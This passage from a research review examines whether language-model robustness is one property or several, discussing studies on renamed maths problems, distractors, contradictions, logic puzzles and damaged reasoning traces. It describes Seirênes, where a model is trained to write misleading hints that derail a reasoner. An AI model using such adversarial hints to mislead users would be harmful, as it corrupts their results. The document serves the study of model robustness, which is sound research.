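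In another experiment, Golikov and colleagues put several unrelated problems in one prompt, with no scrambled text to decode, and scored only the last. All the open-weight models became less accurate on the last problem as the number before it grew, while the commercial models held up better. The gap between the two groups therefore also appears under a very different kind of difficulty. The commercial models might be more robust in general, or they might just be better at long and complicated tasks. Results from eight models that fall into two clusters can't distinguish these explanations, because almost any trait that differs between the clusters will correlate with every other trait that does.

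Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) argue the opposite in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, that robustness in mathematics "is not a scalar property", meaning one number cannot capture it. They took all 1,051 problems they could collect from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and made five variants of each. Four only renamed the variables. In a problem about a buoy made of cones, for example, the letter V for volume might become "calendar", a string of random letters or, most misleadingly, "surfacearea". The fifth changed the mathematical setting and the answer but kept the plan of the proof, so it tests whether a model can apply a method to a new case.

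All 18 models lost accuracy under every type of variant, and they lost the most on the rewritten problems. The conference version of *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* reports that o3, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model, solved 51.5% of the original problems. Its accuracy was 4.7 percentage points lower with new names and 12.9 points lower with new settings. The gap between the two kinds of variant was still large for the strongest models.

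That gap does not show that there are two properties. If nearly every model loses a little to renaming and a lot to rewriting, a single property tested at two levels of severity would explain it. The rewritten problems may also be harder. The original buoy problem has a neat answer, a ratio of 2√5/5, while the rewritten version requires finding the root of a cubic equation, a value of about 1.552. The plan is the same for both, but the rewritten version has more steps where the solver can make a mistake.

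Hao and colleagues found better evidence by trying to repair the failures. They gave models the opening of an expert's solution and let them continue. This fixed a substantial share of the failures caused by renaming but had a limited effect on those caused by rewriting. If both came from the same weakness, the same help should have worked on both, unless the rewritten problems were so much harder that the opening was no longer enough. The result supports separate causes of failure within a model. It does not show whether some models are prone to one cause and other models to the other, which determines whether a single score can rank them.

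The quality of the rewritten problems is also uncertain. Five runs of o3 judged each one, and the researchers accepted it only after two consecutive rounds of unanimous approval. They calculate that flawed problems should almost never get through, but they assume the judges' errors are independent, and five runs of one model are likely to miss the same flaws. The researchers also checked a tenth of the accepted problems by hand.

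### Whether practice carries over

The second prediction, that training against one kind of change helps with the others, had mixed support in image recognition. In experiments by Laugros and colleagues, training against one kind of noise also protected models against other kinds, but training against ordinary image damage did not protect them against attacks.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, trained language models against distractors. One model played two roles. As the adversary, it wrote plausible but misleading hints for a mathematics problem, and as the reasoner it tried to solve the problem anyway. In the standard set-up, the reasoner made eight attempts without a hint and eight with each of two hints. The adversary's reward was

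> reward = success rate without the hint − success rate with the hint

so it earned most from hints that derailed the reasoner on problems it could otherwise solve. The reasoner's reward was for correct answers, with or without hints. As the reasoner learned to resist one sort of hint, the adversary had to find another. Its hints typically turned into half-true steps towards a solution.

Zhang and colleagues then tested a trained 4-billion-parameter model on other kinds of change. MATH-Perturb has a "simple" set, where the original solution method still works, and a "hard" set, where it doesn't. The other three sets add distracting material to grade-school mathematics problems (GSMIR) and to general and science questions (MMLU and OpenBookQA). The table compares the trained model with the model it was trained from and with InT and SAGE, two methods that train with hints. The first three columns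 of figures show accuracy. The last three show how much the distractors degraded performance, so lower is better in those columns.

| Model | Seven ordinary benchmarks | MATH-Perturb, simple | MATH-Perturb, hard | GSMIR | MMLU | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8 | 93.9 | 73.9 | 2.96 | 9.39 | 19.03 |
| SAGE | 48.2 | 95.7 | 76.3 | 4.34 | 7.54 | 19.62 |
| InT | 53.3 | 94.8 | 76.1 | 7.39 | 8.25 | 17.92 |
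| Seirênes | 58.0 | 97.4 | 79.1 | 3.05 | 4.91 | 16.21 |

After training against distractors, the model scored 3.5 points higher on the simple set of restructured problems and 5.2 points higher on the hard set. These gains could arise because robustness is a single property, or because the model became better at mathematics in general. It also gained 10.2 points on unaltered mathematics benchmarks, so the gains on restructured problems may have nothing to do with robustness.

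A control group could have settled this. Zhang and colleagues trained the same starting model by two standard methods, with the same budget and no hints, and it scored 52.1 and 53.7 on the ordinary benchmarks, but they left those two versions out of their comparison on perturbed problems. SAGE is a partial substitute for that control. It barely improved ordinary accuracy but gained 2.4 points on the hard set without any practice against misleading hints, so training on distractors isn't the only way to get part of the benefit.

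The distractor results are also uneven. Degradation almost halved on MMLU and fell modestly on OpenBookQA, but it stayed the same on GSMIR, the set closest to the training material. The model had lost only about 3 points there to begin with, which left little room for improvement. The InT results are harder to reconcile with the idea that robustness is a single property, because InT made the model better at ordinary and restructured problems but more than doubled its degradation on GSMIR. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but do not claim to have shown, that practice with helpful hints may make a model rely too much on whatever else appears in the prompt.

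The misleading hints written by the small trained model also lowered the accuracy of leading GPT and Gemini models by about 4 or 5 points. That model had learned to write the hints by exploiting its own weaknesses, and much stronger models evidently share some of them. But this finding covers only one kind of change, so it doesn't show that a model that resists such hints will also cope with typing errors.

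### The study that would settle it

The evidence rules out a strict ranking of models on a single scale of robustness. gpt-4o-mini and phi4-mini change order by wide margins depending on the kind of change, and so do Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 8B. But the evidence doesn't show that the kinds of robustness are independent, since two styles of paraphrase rank models almost identically and the leading commercial models withstood nearly every form of scrambling that they did not refuse to process. Nobody has measured how closely the kinds are related. Existing studies test too few models, too few kinds of change, or changes too mild to separate the models.

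A better study would need perhaps 40 models. With that many, an observed correlation of 0.5 between two kinds of robustness would have a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.7, and an observed correlation of 0.9 would have one of about 0.8 to 0.95, which is precise enough to tell a loose relation from a close one. The models should come from many developers, because related models, such as three sizes of Llama, don't provide independent evidence.

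Each kind of change should be set to lower scores by about the same amount. If paraphrasing lowers every model's score by half a point, the ranking of the models under paraphrase will be mostly due to chance. The researchers could adjust each kind of change until it lowered the scores of a separate group of models by about 10 points, and then use that setting for the 40 models in the study.

Repeated runs matter because noise makes related properties look unrelated. Suppose that the researchers measure each kind of robustness twice, on different problems, and call the correlation between the two measurements its reliability. Then, approximately,

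> observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second)

If both reliabilities are 0.6, two scores that measure the same property will have a correlation of only 0.6, and a careless reader will conclude that they measure different things. It is therefore useful to compare the correlation between typing-error and distractor scores with the correlation between two separate measurements of the typing-error score.

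A noisy baseline has the opposite effect. Every accuracy drop is relative to the model's score on the original problems. If that score is too high by chance, the model will seem to lose a lot under every kind of change, and unrelated drops will look correlated. Running the originals several times and using different runs as the baseline for different kinds of change removes this false correlation.

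With six kinds of change, 300 problems and five runs of every version, each model would give 10,500 answers, about as many as in the minimal design described earlier. If the standard deviation of losses across models were 5 points, the reliability of each score would be nearly 0.9.

The researchers could learn more from each answer by recording a graded measure instead of only right or wrong. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reward Auditor* for reward models, which score the replies of language models during training. They test each reward model under ten kinds of change separately and measure how far its confidence in the better of two replies falls, so they can detect a weakness before the model prefers the worse reply. They report a weakness only if the fall is statistically significant and larger than a margin the user chooses, and they correct for the false alarms that come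 with running many tests. When a language model's confidence isn't available, researchers can use the share of repeated attempts that succeed instead.

Some of the tests should combine changes, because real messages combine them too. When Romanou and colleagues applied two changes to MMLU questions, one after the other, the accuracy of Qwen3 8B fell by up to about 45%, far more than under either change alone, and the result depended on which change came first. Even a complete set of scores for single changes might not predict these effects.

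To complete the study, the researchers would train several copies of one model on the same problems for the same time: one copy on the originals, one on misspelt versions, one on versions with distractors, and so on. They would then test every copy on every kind of change. If robustness is one property, each copy trained on changed problems should outperform the copy trained on the originals under every kind of change. If it is several properties, each copy should improve mainly on the kind of change it was trained on.

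## Whether ignoring harmless changes and noticing real ones go together

Most of the tests compared so far reward a model for keeping its answer, so the program that always prints "53" would get a perfect score on them. A model that is good at ignoring harmless changes may still miss real ones.

### Two kinds of error

A model can react to something that doesn't matter, or fail to react to something that does:

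| | The model keeps its answer | The model changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless change: the bakery also sold 7 loaves of bread | Right (53) | Overreaction (60, for example) |
| Real change: the bakery also sold 7 more boxes of muffins | Missed change (53) | Right, if the new answer is 95 |

Stability scores cover only harmless changes, and averaging them with scores on real changes doesn't solve the problem, because programs that behave very differently can get the same average. A program that never changes its answer scores 100% on harmless changes and 0% on real ones. A program that changes its answer every time scores the reverse, if any new answer to a real change counts as a success. A program that changes its answer at random half the time scores 50% on both, so all three programs average 50%.

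Psychologists who study perception use two numbers for problems like this. Let H be the share of real changes that a model reacts to, and F the share of harmless ones. Then

> discrimination = z(H) − z(F)

where z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. Suppose that model C reacts to 90% of real changes and 30% of harmless ones, while model D reacts to 70% and 10%. Both have a discrimination of 1.8. They are equally good at telling the two kinds of change apart, but C changes its answer more readily. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) splits accuracy in a similar way, into a bias towards one answer and a measure of sensitivity.

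If models differ mainly in how readily they change their answers, those that miss fewer real changes will also react to more harmless ones, and the two skills will look opposed. If they differ mainly in how well they tell real changes from harmless ones, models that make fewer errors of one kind will also make fewer of the other.

### Methods that no longer fit

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, took 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a set of American school competition problems. Twelve PhD students wrote a simple and a hard version of each, with as few edits as possible. The original method still solves the simple version but not the hard one. Both versions have new answers, so repeating the old answer always fails.

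In one original problem, three people are chosen at random from ten at a round table, and the task is to find the probability that they sat in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people, and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. Only 20 of the 720 ordered choices qualify, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

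These are the scores of some of the 18 models, in percent:

| Model | Original | Simple | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

Huang and colleagues report drops of 16.49 points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini from the simple versions to the hard ones. Measured from the originals, the drops are 15.8 and 14.3 points.

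The hard versions also need more advanced mathematics, so a model could notice the change and still fail. To separate the two causes, Huang and colleagues read 20 errors on hard problems whose easier versions the model had solved. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors, and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, to keeping the original problem's assumptions or method. With only 20 errors, the true share for o1-mini could be from about 20% to 60%. If it is 40%, these errors would account for roughly half of o1-mini's drop.

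An automatic count of repeated answers would have found much less. For 15 of the 18 models, under 10% of the errors on hard problems matched the original answer. A model that misses a change often uses the old method but gets a new wrong answer, so a tester has to read the working to see what happened.

Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt as an example. Nearly every model improved on the simple versions. On the hard ones, the example helped models with some problems but misled them on others that they had solved without it. Most models gained less than 5 points on the hard versions.

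If models that keep a method when it works also tend to drop it when it doesn't, models that lost little on the simple versions should also have lost little on the hard ones. The rank correlation between the two losses across the 18 models, calculated from the published scores, is 0.66. But both losses are measured from the same baseline, which can make unrelated drops look correlated. Huang and colleagues report separate scores for problems from MATH's training and test sets, so one loss can be taken from each set. The correlation is then 0.14 or 0.27, depending on which loss comes from which set. The smaller sets are noisier, which also lowers the correlation, and with 18 models each figure is compatible with both no correlation and a moderate one of 0.5.

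Newer models have replaced all 18, but the gap persists, at least among small models. Before its training against distractors, the small model in the 2026 Seirênes experiment still scored 20 points lower on the hard set than on the simple one.

### Questions with no answer

Some changes leave a question with no answer, and the right response is to say so. Golsefid included 389 such questions, of five types. The figures below are average scores from a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, which gave 1 for clearly flagging the problem, 0 for a confident answer and partial credit for responses in between.

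| Why the question has no answer | Average mark, range over four models |
|---|---|
| Essential information is missing | 0.92–0.95 |
| It cites fabricated evidence | 0.78–0.90 |
| Nobody can know the value yet | 0.36–0.74 |
| It refers to an invented entity | 0.33–0.67 |
| It has an impossible premise | 0.07–0.08 for three models, 0.47 for phi4-mini |

The models flagged missing information well over 90% of the time, but three of the four flagged impossible premises only 7% to 8% of the time. The rest of the time, those three did the arithmetic and returned a number. o4-mini, the strongest of the four on ordinary problems, was no better at flagging impossible premises than gpt-4o-mini. phi4-mini, the weakest and the most affected by typing errors, flagged them most often.

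This is weaker evidence for two separate abilities than it looks, because the test lacks a control. For these questions, Golsefid added a prompt telling the model to explain why a question could not be answered if it had a false premise or lacked information. No answerable question came with that prompt, so a program that declined every question would have scored 1.0, and phi4-mini may just decline more readily. Checking this would require giving the models ordinary problems with the same prompt and counting how often each model refused them.

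The prompt may also explain the high scores on problems with missing information. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026), a Bangla version of GSM-Plus, includes "critical thinking" variants, which in the original benchmark leave out a necessary statement. Under a standard prompt, six models scored between 6.6% and 31.8% on them. The models and the language differ from Golsefid's, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the warning in the prompt. GPT-OSS-120B scored highest on reworded problems, with 89.8%, but Llama 3.3 70B scored highest on the critical-thinking variants.

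A model can also be labelled non-robust because it missed a change that matters. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, examined the robustness labels that Štefánik and colleagues released for their competition. A model that solves the original problem counts as non-robust if any one kind of change lowers its accuracy by at least 25 points. One kind adds a premise that contradicts the rest of the problem. Across eight systems, this contradiction was the deciding change in 43% of cases, while surface changes such as typing errors decided 10% or fewer. These shares come from only seven problems, but a user who took "non-robust" to mean "easily confused by rewording" would often be wrong.

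Ishraq and colleagues then tested two small models on other competition problems with an added contradiction. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B never flagged the contradiction in 274 attempts, and in 44% of attempts it gave the answer to the original problem. Qwen3.5-4B reached its length limit without declining to answer in 79% of attempts.

They measured familiarity by how predictable a problem's text was to a model. On MATH problems, most of the robustness labels depended on a harmless change, moving the problem to a new setting. In a random pair of one robust and one non-robust case, the robust one was more familiar 68% of the time. On the olympiad problems, where contradictions mattered most, it was more familiar only 36% of the time. Familiarity may help a model ignore harmless changes but also make it miss real ones.

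The two sets differ in other ways, and the olympiad figure is based on 34 labelled cases. In a separate test, Qwen3.5-4B flagged contradictions in 23% of attempts on the most familiar fifth of problems and 39% on the least familiar fifth. The link between familiarity and flagging was weaker when Ishraq and colleagues compared problems of similar length, and that weaker link might be due to chance.

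### Logic puzzles

Logic puzzles allow cleaner tests, because a program can work out the right answer exactly. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) uses 2-SAT puzzles. Each rule in these puzzles gives two options, at least one of which must hold, such as "Ana is on the Red team or Ben is on the Blue team". The model has to say whether any assignment of people to teams satisfies every rule, and give one if so.

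Each rule amounts to two implications, such as "if Ana isn't Red, Ben must be Blue" and "if Ben isn't Blue, Ana must be Red." A set of rules is impossible to satisfy exactly when, for some person, one chain of implications leads from Red to Blue and another leads back from Blue to Red.

The table shows results, in percent, for sets of about 50 rules. Each figure comes from ten puzzles in six wordings, and the solvable puzzles all come from one family.

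| Model | Impossible sets: says so | Solvable sets: says so | Solvable sets: gives a valid assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.7 | 98.3 | 13.3 |
| QwQ 32B | 40.0 | 96.7 | 58.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56.7 | 100.0 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 81.7 | 100.0 | 61.7 |

Llama 3.3 70B came close to calling every puzzle solvable. It called solvable puzzles solvable at least 93% of the time in every family and at every length, so it would look very robust if tested on those alone. But over all lengths it also called 88.3% of the impossible sets solvable, and the last column shows that it usually couldn't produce a solution.

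Es-sebbani and colleagues also changed the structure of puzzles while keeping the number of rules fixed. In an impossible set, for example, they could make the two chains equally long, or one long and the other short. This changes the reasoning needed, but the answer stays the same and the text looks similar. They report that such changes shifted performance sharply even with surface statistics held fixed.

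The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds. Changing the chain lengths is the cleanest test, since it leaves the numbers of rules and names unchanged. Chains of equal length were harder at 75 rules, but not consistently at other sizes. Other structural changes had stronger effects, but they also changed the visible text. For example, one changed the number of different names, and another changed the balance between rules that require Red and rules that require Blue.

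The same models that missed contradictions also overreacted to harmless changes in presentation. Shuffling the rules changed accuracy in all four families and raised it in one. Retelling the rules as detective, spy or heist stories lowered accuracy by about 25 points. However, the solvable and impossible puzzles came from different generators and may differ in style.

In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) use matched pairs of problems so that a model can't score well by always giving the same answer. The problems are 3-SAT, sets of rules with three options each. The researchers turned each impossible set into a solvable one with a single edit, such as reversing one option. A model gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both sets correctly, so always answering "solvable" earns 50% accuracy but a pair score of zero.

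With 25 or more variables, every model except GPT-5 had accuracy near 50%, and pair scores were often below 0.2. A guesser that answers "solvable" with probability p gets both members of a pair right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25, so those models showed no sign of telling solvable sets from unsolvable ones. GPT-5 had a pair score of 0.79 at 25 variables and 0.35 at 50, where only about a fifth of its runs finished.

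### One ability or two

Researchers could treat responding to real changes as part of robustness, as a separate ability, or as half of a single ability that also includes ignoring harmless changes.

Huang and colleagues take the broad view of robustness, arguing that a truly robust model should solve the simple versions and judge whether a change has fundamentally altered the problem. The case for this is practical, since a wrong total does the bakery the same harm whether the model added the loaves or overlooked the extra boxes. But it is hard to decide how large a change should count. Enough edits can turn any problem into any other, so without a limit on their size, robustness would just mean accuracy on new problems. A combined score also hides which error a model makes, as the competition labels do. That would matter little if the two error rates ranked models in nearly the same order.

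The case for separate abilities is strongest for problems with impossible premises. To notice an impossible premise, a model has to go back and compare its result with the premise. Ordinary problems never require this step, so a model can be very good at arithmetic and at ignoring typing errors without ever doing it. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) separates the two abilities by defining one quantity for how much a model's output shifts under irrelevant changes and another for how far it departs from a rule of inference. Evidence that the abilities are separate would be stronger if telling models to check the premises made them miss fewer contradictions without making them refuse more ordinary problems or handle distractors better.

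Ignoring the loaves and counting the extra boxes seem more likely to depend on a single ability, because both require understanding that the question is about muffins. If so, a model trained only to ignore irrelevant sentences should also get better at using relevant ones. We can't tell from the Seirênes experiment, because its model also got better at ordinary mathematics.

The answer may therefore depend on the kind of real change. Adding relevant information tests the same judgement as adding a distractor, while adding a contradiction also tests whether the model checks its premises. Researchers could test this by making three versions of each problem, with an irrelevant, a relevant or a contradictory addition of similar length. They would keep the instructions the same and measure discrimination separately for the relevant and contradictory additions. *FormInv* (2026) does part of this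 for mathematical statements. It pairs each of 50 true theorems with a false version made by one subtle edit, such as dropping a condition, so that a model can't score well by calling everything true.

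## What perturbations do to the reasoning steps and inside the model

Nearly every score so far depends on the final answer, which may not show how the model reached it. Suppose a model reads the bakery problem with the loaves of bread added and writes "8 × 6 = 46, and 46 + 7 = 53". It has made an arithmetic slip and counted the bread instead of the single muffins, but the two mistakes cancel, so a scoring program marks the answer correct. Another model might write "8 × 6 = 46", notice the slip, correct it and reach 53 properly, but it would get the same mark as the first.

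Small models often seem to give correct answers with flawed reasoning. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 reasoning traces from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Between 50% and 69% of each model's correct answers came with flawed reasoning. These figures depend on the study's cut-off for "flawed", and the highest rate may just reflect longer traces, which have more room for error.

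Answers can also get worse while the working looks as good as before. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a misleading passage added to a graduate economics exam lowered models' accuracy from 62.2% to 49.1%. Their explanations stayed coherent, and their answers were as consistent as before when they were asked again.

### Rating the reasoning

Writing out its reasoning might protect a model by letting it work out what a garbled question means. To test this, Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 answer Brittlebench's six multiple-choice benchmarks with and without step-by-step reasoning. The altered questions had typing errors, missing small words or extra spaces. The last column is calculated from the published accuracies.

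| | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop | Increase in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 points | 35% |
| With reasoning | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 points | 34% |

Reasoning made the drop in accuracy 0.41 points smaller, which is statistically significant because the test used almost 250,000 answers. But the changes still raised the error rate by about a third, with or without reasoning. Reasoning prevented roughly one error in eight on both original and altered questions, so it made the model more accurate but not much less sensitive to the changes. These figures exclude questions where the scoring program could not find an answer in the reply, so they would miss any harm the changes did by causing such replies.

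Reasoning may even make models more vulnerable to typos. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced a letter in a tenth of the words with one from a neighbouring key. GPT-5.4 scored about 91% on clean text with its reasoning mode on or off, but the typos lowered its accuracy by 14.7 points with reasoning on and 9.3 points with it off. The sample was small, so the size of the gap is uncertain. In the economics exam, models that reason by default lost about as much accuracy as the others.

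Romanou and colleagues also examined whether the altered questions led to worse reasoning. They removed the final answer from each of Claude's traces, then had GPT-5 rate the trace from 0 to 100 and told it to ignore whether the answer was right. The average was about 89 for the original questions and a little over 2 points lower for the altered ones. GPT-5 scored coherence, completeness, clarity and justification separately, but these scores correlated with one another at 0.9 or above, so they amounted to one general impression.

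The judge was also given the correct answer, so it may have marked down traces that were leading to a wrong option. That probably can't explain the whole fall in the average score. Only about 2.4 more traces per hundred ended in a wrong answer, and even if each lost 50 points, the average would fall by only 1.2. So some traces that still reached the right answer probably got lower marks too.

Lower marks don't necessarily mean worse reasoning. A trace that stops to work out what a garbled word means may lose marks for clarity, even though this is the right thing to do. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) gives reason to suspect that judges are biased in this way. It tested models as judges of mathematical solutions whose steps a program could check. The models did well on solutions in a standard form but often rejected valid ones in a less familiar form. Unfamiliar working sometimes led them to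 reject a correct final answer too. A fall of 2 points on a 100-point scale is small enough that such a bias could explain much of it.

### Comparing the words of two traces

Another approach is to compare the text of two traces. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can*, tested Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on questions that involve time. They shuffled the words, added distractors or rephrased the question, then measured how much the reasoning changed:

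> overlap = number of different words in both traces / number of different words in either trace

The average overlap was about 0.33 for every kind of change, while the share of exactly correct answers moved by no more than 0.2 percentage points. That small movement is weak evidence of stable answers. In this test, the model's answer exactly matched the expected one on only 1.1% of the original questions, so its accuracy had almost no room to fall. Sahoo and colleagues report an accuracy above 70% elsewhere and don't explain the difference. An overlap of 0.33 may suggest unstable reasoning, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how much two traces overlap when the model answers the same question twice.

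Their overall robustness score was about 0.74. Of this, 0.6 came from two terms that reward a model for not losing accuracy and for not departing further from the reference steps. A model that got nothing right would still receive the full 0.6, because it would have no accuracy to lose.

Word overlap is a poor measure of reasoning in any case. Take "8 boxes of 6 make 48, and 5 more make 53" as the first trace and compare it with two others:

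| Second trace | Overlap | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 boxes of 6 make 48, and 7 more make 55 | 0.67 | No |
| Multiply 6 by 8 to get 48, then add the 5 singles: 53 | 0.28 | Yes |

The wrong trace scores more than twice as high as the right one because it copies the first trace's phrasing.

*Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) uses more sophisticated tools and scores the final answer separately. It compares traces with BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how close words are in meaning, and uses another model to detect contradictions between neighbouring steps. Even these tools might miss the mistake in the table, because the 7 contradicts the problem, not the step before it. Similarity can help show that a perturbation changed the trace, but somebody has to check the steps against the problem to find out whether the reasoning got worse.

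### Damaging a model's own working

A tester who changes the trace directly knows where the damage is and can tell from the final answer whether the model recovered. von Recum and colleagues did this with nine open-weight models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using mathematics, science and logic problems that all the models had solved. Most models recovered from nearly all the changes. Early changes did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least often. The two strongest kept an accuracy above 99% even after five wrong steps separated by some of their own reasoning. When a paragraph about slavery and the Constitution replaced a step in a problem about a two-digit number, one model wrote that the passage was off topic and returned to the problem.

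The recovery rate for wrong steps may be too high, because a language model wrote the steps and some may have been correct. In the published example, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a result 12 less than nine times the original number. The supposedly wrong step sets 500 plus the original number equal to nine times that number minus 12, which is correct.

von Recum and colleagues also tried switching models 30% of the way through a trace, after the damage. The table shows how often, in percent, most of the continuations reached the right answer.

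| Model that continued the trace | R1-Distill 1.5B began | R1-Distill Llama 8B began | QwQ-32B began |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 65.3 | 67.5 | 67.1 |
| R1-Distill Llama 8B | 90.8 | 94.0 | 93.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 97.1 | 98.4 | 99.3 |

Which model continues the trace makes a difference of more than 30 points, while which model began it makes a difference of at most about 3. This fits the view that robustness follows from competence. However, some of the smallest model's failures may be due to chance, because testing a model only on problems it has already solved can create a false drop, as explained earlier. Restarting each model from its undamaged traces would show how large that drop is.

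Paraphrasing the trace so far lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, although it was meant to be harmless. In ordinary traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt, such as "wait, let me check". The paraphrases cut this to 7%, and the models then continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in only 8% of sentences. After the other interventions, doubt rose for about five sentences. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt helps models recover and that paraphrasing lowers accuracy by suppressing it.

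To test the role of doubt, they added the word "Wait" after each intervention on the logic problems. When the intervention came early, this improved recovery from an unrelated train of thought by 20.5 points, so prompting doubt can clearly help a model whose reasoning has gone off topic. It improved recovery from a paraphrase by only 3.0 points, and from a Wikipedia paragraph by 3.2 points, even though the Wikipedia text had not suppressed doubt. The loss of doubt may therefore explain only part of the harm from paraphrasing. Paraphrasing was also a larger intervention, because it rewrote all the reasoning up to that point, while the other interventions changed only the latest step.

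Recovering from a perturbation can make a model's reasoning trace much longer. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph made traces 229% longer on average, not counting the paragraph itself. Two models account for much of that average. One of them, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote traces about 400% longer even when the inserted step was correct, so something other than the damage must have affected its traces. Among the other eight models, a correct step added less than 14%, but the Wikipedia paragraph added at least 53%. Paraphrasing shortened the traces of seven of the nine models by between 22% and 62%, as one would expect if they were checking their work less. A model that needs three times as many words to recover would count as fully robust if we measured only accuracy, even though its user has to wait longer and pay more.

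### Mistakes in a supplied solution

Models do worse when the mistake is in a solution someone else gave them. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal gave 13 models the start of a worked solution to a GSM8K problem, either correct or corrupted, and asked them to finish it. The study used 100 problems for each of five kinds of corruption. The last column shows how much the retention ratio rose with each tenfold increase in model size.

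| Corruption | Average drop | Largest drop | Rise in retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false calculation | 18.0 points | 58 points | 0.194 |
| A change of units | 8.6 points | 33 points | 0.065 |
| A false claim attributed to the problem's author | 2.8 points | 17 points | 0.026 |
| Skipped steps | 2.2 points | 15 points | 0.031 |
| Irrelevant extra steps | 0.4 points | 6 points | 0.006 |

Model size helped most against false calculations. The exact slopes are uncertain because the sizes of the Claude, GPT and Gemini models are guesses. The losses from changed units may also be too high. If a question doesn't say which unit to use, a correct answer in seconds may be marked wrong if the answer key is in minutes.

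Aravindan and Kejriwal argue that the different slopes reflect distinct abilities rather than a single robustness factor. But, as with the renamed and rewritten Putnam problems, a single ability tested at different levels of difficulty could produce the same pattern. Irrelevant steps barely affected even the small models, so the large ones had almost no room to improve.

Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between losses from false calculations and losses from changed units, calculated from the published results, is 0.66, so models that lost more from one mostly lost more from the other. Yet GPT-4o-mini lost 20 points to changed units and none to false claims by the author, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 7 points to changed units and 17 to false claims. The gap between the two models on units is only about twice its standard error and depends on the disputed scoring, but their gap on false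 claims is more than three times its standard error. The scores therefore seem to reflect both a common element and some real differences between models.

The models in this study lost far more accuracy to false calculations than von Recum and colleagues' models lost to wrong steps. This may be partly because the latter were all trained to reason at length. The task also differed, since a model asked to complete a supplied solution may take that solution as given. GPT-4o-mini received the line "42 + 14 = 54", halved the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. Gemini 3 Flash, given a similar error in another problem, called it a typo and corrected it. Mistral Large redid the calculation without saying which line was wrong.

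A model may be able to recover from an error without locating it. In a separate test by von Recum and colleagues, QwQ-32B found the first mistake in supplied solutions for 90% of arithmetic problems but only 67% of logical deductions. Yet it nearly always recovered when its own reasoning on logic problems was damaged.

### Looking inside the model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which turns the numbers that represent the text into new numbers, called activations. Researchers can read and alter activations only if they have access to the model's weights, and they have mostly studied small models. The largest model whose internals are examined in the three studies below has about 9 billion parameters. A few extra tests in these studies used larger models but looked only at their answers.

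Zhu and colleagues studied attention, which determines how much the model draws on each earlier token. Typing errors split familiar words into unusual fragments, which often received disproportionate attention. Filler words such as "um" lengthened the prompt but had little effect on attention or accuracy.

The location of the swapped characters affected which answers went wrong, but the amount of diverted attention did not predict this. When the swaps hit a number in a grade-school problem, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 33% otherwise. But swapping the digits of 16 gives 61, which changes the problem. A model that works from 61 has reasoned correctly about the text it was given, so some of these failures are not evidence of brittleness.

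In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues used problems that contained an irrelevant sentence, and corrupted either that sentence or an equally long stretch of relevant text. Accuracy fell by 21.0 points when they corrupted the relevant text and by 2.5 points when they corrupted the irrelevant sentence, although the fragments drew attention in both cases. The objection about digits applies here too if the relevant text included numbers.

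To separate the effects of attention and content, the researchers ran each model on the clean and corrupted versions of a problem and copied the attention pattern, the word representations, or both from the clean run into the corrupted one. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy this recovered. A negative figure means that accuracy fell further.

| Copied from the clean run | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
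|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | −41% | −25% | −59% |
| Words only | 56% | 25% | −27% |
| Both | 71% | 54% | 45% |

Clean attention did not help while the words were still corrupted, presumably because the model attended to the right positions but found the wrong content there. Each figure comes from 100 problems and is imprecise. For example, the 71% could be anywhere from 41% to 103%. In a fourth model, Qwen3.5-9B, restoring both produced no significant recovery. Restoring both also puts back much of the original input, so some recovery would be likely whatever caused the damage.

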